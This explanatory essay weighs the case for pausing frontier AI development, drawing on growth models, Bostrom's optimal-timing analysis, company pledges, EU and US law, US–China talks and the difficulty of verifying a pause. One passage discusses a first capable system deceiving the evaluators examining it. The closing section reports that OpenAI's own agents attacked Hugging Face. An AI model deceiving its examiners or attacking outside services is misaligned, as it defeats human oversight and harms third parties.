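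The European Union faced the early half of the dilemma with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, with most of the rules sorted by use, such as hiring or policing. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators who were still negotiating the law had to add rules for general-purpose models. If they had finished two years sooner, the law would have barely covered the systems that now cause the most concern.

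AI's speed shortens the time between when it is too early to act and when it is too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He notes that four years earlier, models struggled to produce even one sensible line of code, whereas they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

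Collingridge's advice was to prefer technologies that people can correct easily when they turn out badly. For AI, that favours keeping models on their developers' servers over publishing the weights, and keeping enough trained staff to do a model's work if it has to be withdrawn. The advice doesn't cover a mistake that nobody can reverse, which is the kind MIRI expects. But it suggests judging any proposed delay by whether people's knowledge of AI will grow faster than their dependence on it. Holding back a finished model meets that standard more easily than stopping all research does.

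### Growth and the "time of perils"

Some economists think that slowing technology in general would make a catastrophe more likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. The world passes through each level of technology once, and faster progress reduces the risk at each level by shortening the time spent there.

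Suppose the world must pass through three stages of 20 years each, with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, and is safe afterwards. Its chance of surviving all three is about 87%. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts ten years and the chance rises to 93%. If no safe stage exists, catastrophe comes eventually, however fast progress is. Stopping progress permanently would be a mistake in this model, because the yearly risk would never end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

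That model gives no reason to expect a safe stage, so they add a government that can give up some consumption to buy safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they spend more on protecting it. The hazard rate can then rise for a while before falling, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. This is the hopeful reading of "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but temporary.

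Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. In the model, civilisation has a chance of lasting for ever only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ at 1.5 and today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year. The rate began to fall after about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival was about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years' progress raised that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

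These results apply when all technology speeds up at once, including vaccines and disease monitoring. A pause in AI would slow one technology while protective ones kept advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up but protection does not, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero.

They also assume in their main model that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from introducing one, as in Bostrom's urn, where each new technology is a draw, ten draws may carry the same risk whether they take ten years or a hundred. If haste makes each draw more dangerous, faster progress can raise the total risk, and never drawing again would be safest. Launching a superintelligence looks more like a draw from the urn than a dangerous period that faster progress would shorten.

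The government in the model weighs safety against consumption sensibly and has no rivals. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down could lower the risk if policy were bad enough for long enough. A race between AI companies, or between the United States and China, might be such a case. Their revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high, though growth could still be too fast.

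### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the question directly to AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

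(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, it would drop to 33%.

Bostrom's next model lets people delay the launch while safety research lowers its risk. During the delay, people go on dying at about 2.5% a year. For most starting risks and rates of progress, the best delay is at most a few years, because very fast research soon makes the risk small and very slow research lowers it too little to justify waiting. Long delays are best only when the risk starts very high and research is fairly slow but still useful.

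In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He supposes weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": build the system quickly, then hold it back for months or a few years.

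MIRI would dispute the assumption behind this plan. If the first such system can deceive the people examining it, its arrival might lead to less safety research that anyone can trust. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, and admits that they would be poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system with a fixed 20% risk would pass three tests in a row 51% of the time, and a system with a 10% risk would pass them 73% of the time.

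Bostrom's answer depends even more on whose lives count. He considers only people alive now. The old and the sick gain from an early launch because they cannot wait, while healthy young people can wait longer. If future generations count too, extinction would destroy vastly more than the lives of those now living, and a long delay that makes it less likely becomes easier to justify. Bostrom made that argument in 2003. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned to include this perspective but set it aside for length. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

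### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that every five years of safety work halves this risk. Waiting carries a 0.5% risk of some other catastrophe each year, which a successful launch would end. After a delay of t years, the chance of coming through both dangers is

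0.995^t × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5^(t/5)).

| Delay | Risk run while waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of coming through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 10% | 87.8% |
| 12.6 years | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 1.3% | 89.3% |
| 50 years | 22.2% | 0.02% | 77.8% |

The best delay is about twelve and a half years. By then, another year of safety work removes about as much risk as another year of waiting adds. Any delay between 10 and 15 years gives a chance of a good outcome above 90%. A 50-year delay is slightly worse than none, even though the launch itself would by then be almost perfectly safe.

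The rate of safety progress matters more. If the launch risk halves every year, the best delay is about five years. If it halves every ten years, the best delay is about 16 years. If it takes 30 years to halve, the best delay is again about five years, and if it takes 40, the best delay is zero. The best delay is also zero if the launch risk never falls, because waiting then only adds danger.

Even if the best delay is zero, launching isn't a good idea for everyone. At 0.5% a year, the total risk of waiting reaches 20% after about 44 years, so someone who cared only about the next 40 years would prefer no launch at all. The example favours an early launch because it counts the whole future and assumes that success ends the other dangers.

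Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) balances the same two kinds of danger. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and the 3.5% in the table is similar. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. For example, replacing the 0.5% with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year shortens the best delay to about two years and raises the risk at launch to about 15%.

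The calculation changes if the danger lies in the power itself, as Nielsen fears. Suppose that superintelligence would add a 1% risk every year for as long as people had it, however well aligned it was. Launching it ten years later would postpone the danger by ten years but not otherwise change it. A delay would help only if people used it to build defences or institutions that brought the 1% down. Otherwise, only a lasting limit on what anyone builds or who can use it would help.

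### The case for a pause and the case against it

Supporters of a pause argue that the world isn't ready for AI systems that exist now or soon will. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs the safety start-up Neolithic, told Common Dreams that he wants a temporary global halt to frontier research because people are unprepared for rogue systems and for AI-enabled bioterrorism and attacks on infrastructure. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates with China to extend the halt. Society could use the time to adapt to the AI it already has and to decide democratically how to proceed.

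A pause would also help with research that more funding alone can't speed up, such as Leike's work on supervision or the theory of training that MIRI wants. If either needs ten years and the industry builds superintelligence in two, no plausible amount of hiring will get the research done in time. This argument is strongest for people who, unlike Christiano and Marks, expect progress on such problems without stronger models to study.

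One objection to pausing training is that engineers would keep improving chips and algorithms, so the first model after the pause could be much more capable than the last one before it. Suppose these improvements double the effective computing power available for training every six months. After a two-year pause, developers could use 16 times as much in a single step. They would then skip several of the small steps that some people hope to learn from. To avoid this, Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better algorithms and the computing infrastructure for advanced AI. That would make the jump less likely, but the ban would reach much further into universities and industry.

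A pause may also let less careful developers get ahead. In the worked example, if four companies wait twelve and a half years and a fifth launches after one year, the world faces a launch risk of about 17% instead of 3.5%. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes, where outsiders would know less about it and a coup would be easier to prepare. Supporters of a global pause share the worry about rivals, which is why they want China included. This worry is a much better argument against a pause by one company than against a treaty that the leading countries enforce.

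The third drawback of delay is the benefits people would miss. Some of the 170,000 people who die each day might have lived if a superintelligence had arrived sooner, though nobody can know how many. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models during a halt to new frontier training, and new drugs would need clinical trials even if a superintelligence discovered them. The loss from one year's delay is therefore probably smaller than the number of deaths suggests, but over decades it could be enormous.

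Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to go wrong. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse another when they needed it. A strong enforcement agency could become a tool of oppression. A temporary ban could become permanent, because each new set of officials would find a reason to wait a little longer. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. Such a pause needs no new agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead today is only a few months. That might be enough for the early burst of safety research he hopes for, but it is far less than the twelve and a half years in the example or the time MIRI wants.

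### What the companies have promised

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Evaluators such as those now reviewing OpenAI's work can tell the public whether a company is being careful, but their presence doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

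Anthropic had once gone further, promising to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the objection about careless rivals company policy. If Bostrom is right that leads are only a few months long, the condition for pausing may seldom apply. The change also shows that a voluntary promise offers little assurance once it becomes burdensome, since the company that made it can withdraw it.

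TVW reports that both employees and leaders of major AI companies have raised concerns in recent months about the pace of development. Earlier, in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff voice concerns about risk without retaliation, but did not ask for a pause.

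Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in November that a good future probably requires the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. A chief executive who thinks every company should slow down can still believe it would be useless for one company to do so alone, so such agreement may change nothing until someone can make all the companies slow down.

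The White House has not tried to do that. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Developers also let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, but TVW notes that this too is voluntary.

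### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate law that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Neither set of rules limits how capable a model may become.

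In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws make it harder for a company to hide a danger, but they don't limit how fast it can develop AI. Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI, so these rules may not last.

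A bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would prohibit the development and use of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. After the November elections, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to act, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The pause would give engineers time, while the ban on superintelligence is closer to the lasting limit that follows from Nielsen's argument.

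### The United States and China

Any long pause would need the cooperation of the United States and China, the two countries with leading AI companies. They have begun to talk, but not about a pause. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue that would meet by November. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

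Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, says Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. The two governments still had to settle the details of the warning channel.

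The most specific result concerned weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The word "major" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Rediff also quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which mentioned human control only in general terms. It will be hard to hold either government to an understanding that the two describe differently.

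On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Such controls could lengthen the American lead, giving an American company or the US government time it could use to pause. They could also convince China that talk of safety is a way to keep it behind. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

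### Whether anyone could check

The measures differ both in their legal force and in what outsiders could verify.

| Measure | Legal force | Requires a slowdown? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | No | The evaluators, with the access the company allows |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Voluntary | Only if Anthropic decides so | Mainly Anthropic |
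| White House accord | Voluntary | No | An external auditor |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | No, though the Commission can order a model off the market | The Commission |
| California and New York laws | Binding in those states | No | State officials, mainly through company reports |
| US–China understandings | Political | No | No inspections announced |
| The global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want | Would bind the countries that joined | Yes | Inspectors, if countries admit them |

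A complete stop to the largest training runs would be the easiest limit to check. Those runs need data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see the buildings and their cooling equipment. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that the biggest AI centres were idle. A limit that allowed some work would be much harder to police. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so an inspector would need to know what the chips were computing. A developer could also rent computing power in another country, which the new American rules try to control.

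Inspectors would have even more trouble with algorithms, because researchers can develop a better training method on a modest number of chips and keep it secret. If better methods halved the computing needed for a dangerous model every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Countries would have to keep lowering the limit on training runs, and would eventually be looking for operations small enough to fit in an ordinary building.

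Employees could report what satellites miss, but only if they knew about it and were protected from retaliation. Even an honest company might wrongly certify that it had complied. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. For the next few years, inspectors could probably verify a freeze on the largest training runs, but neither the United States nor China has yet agreed to let them in.
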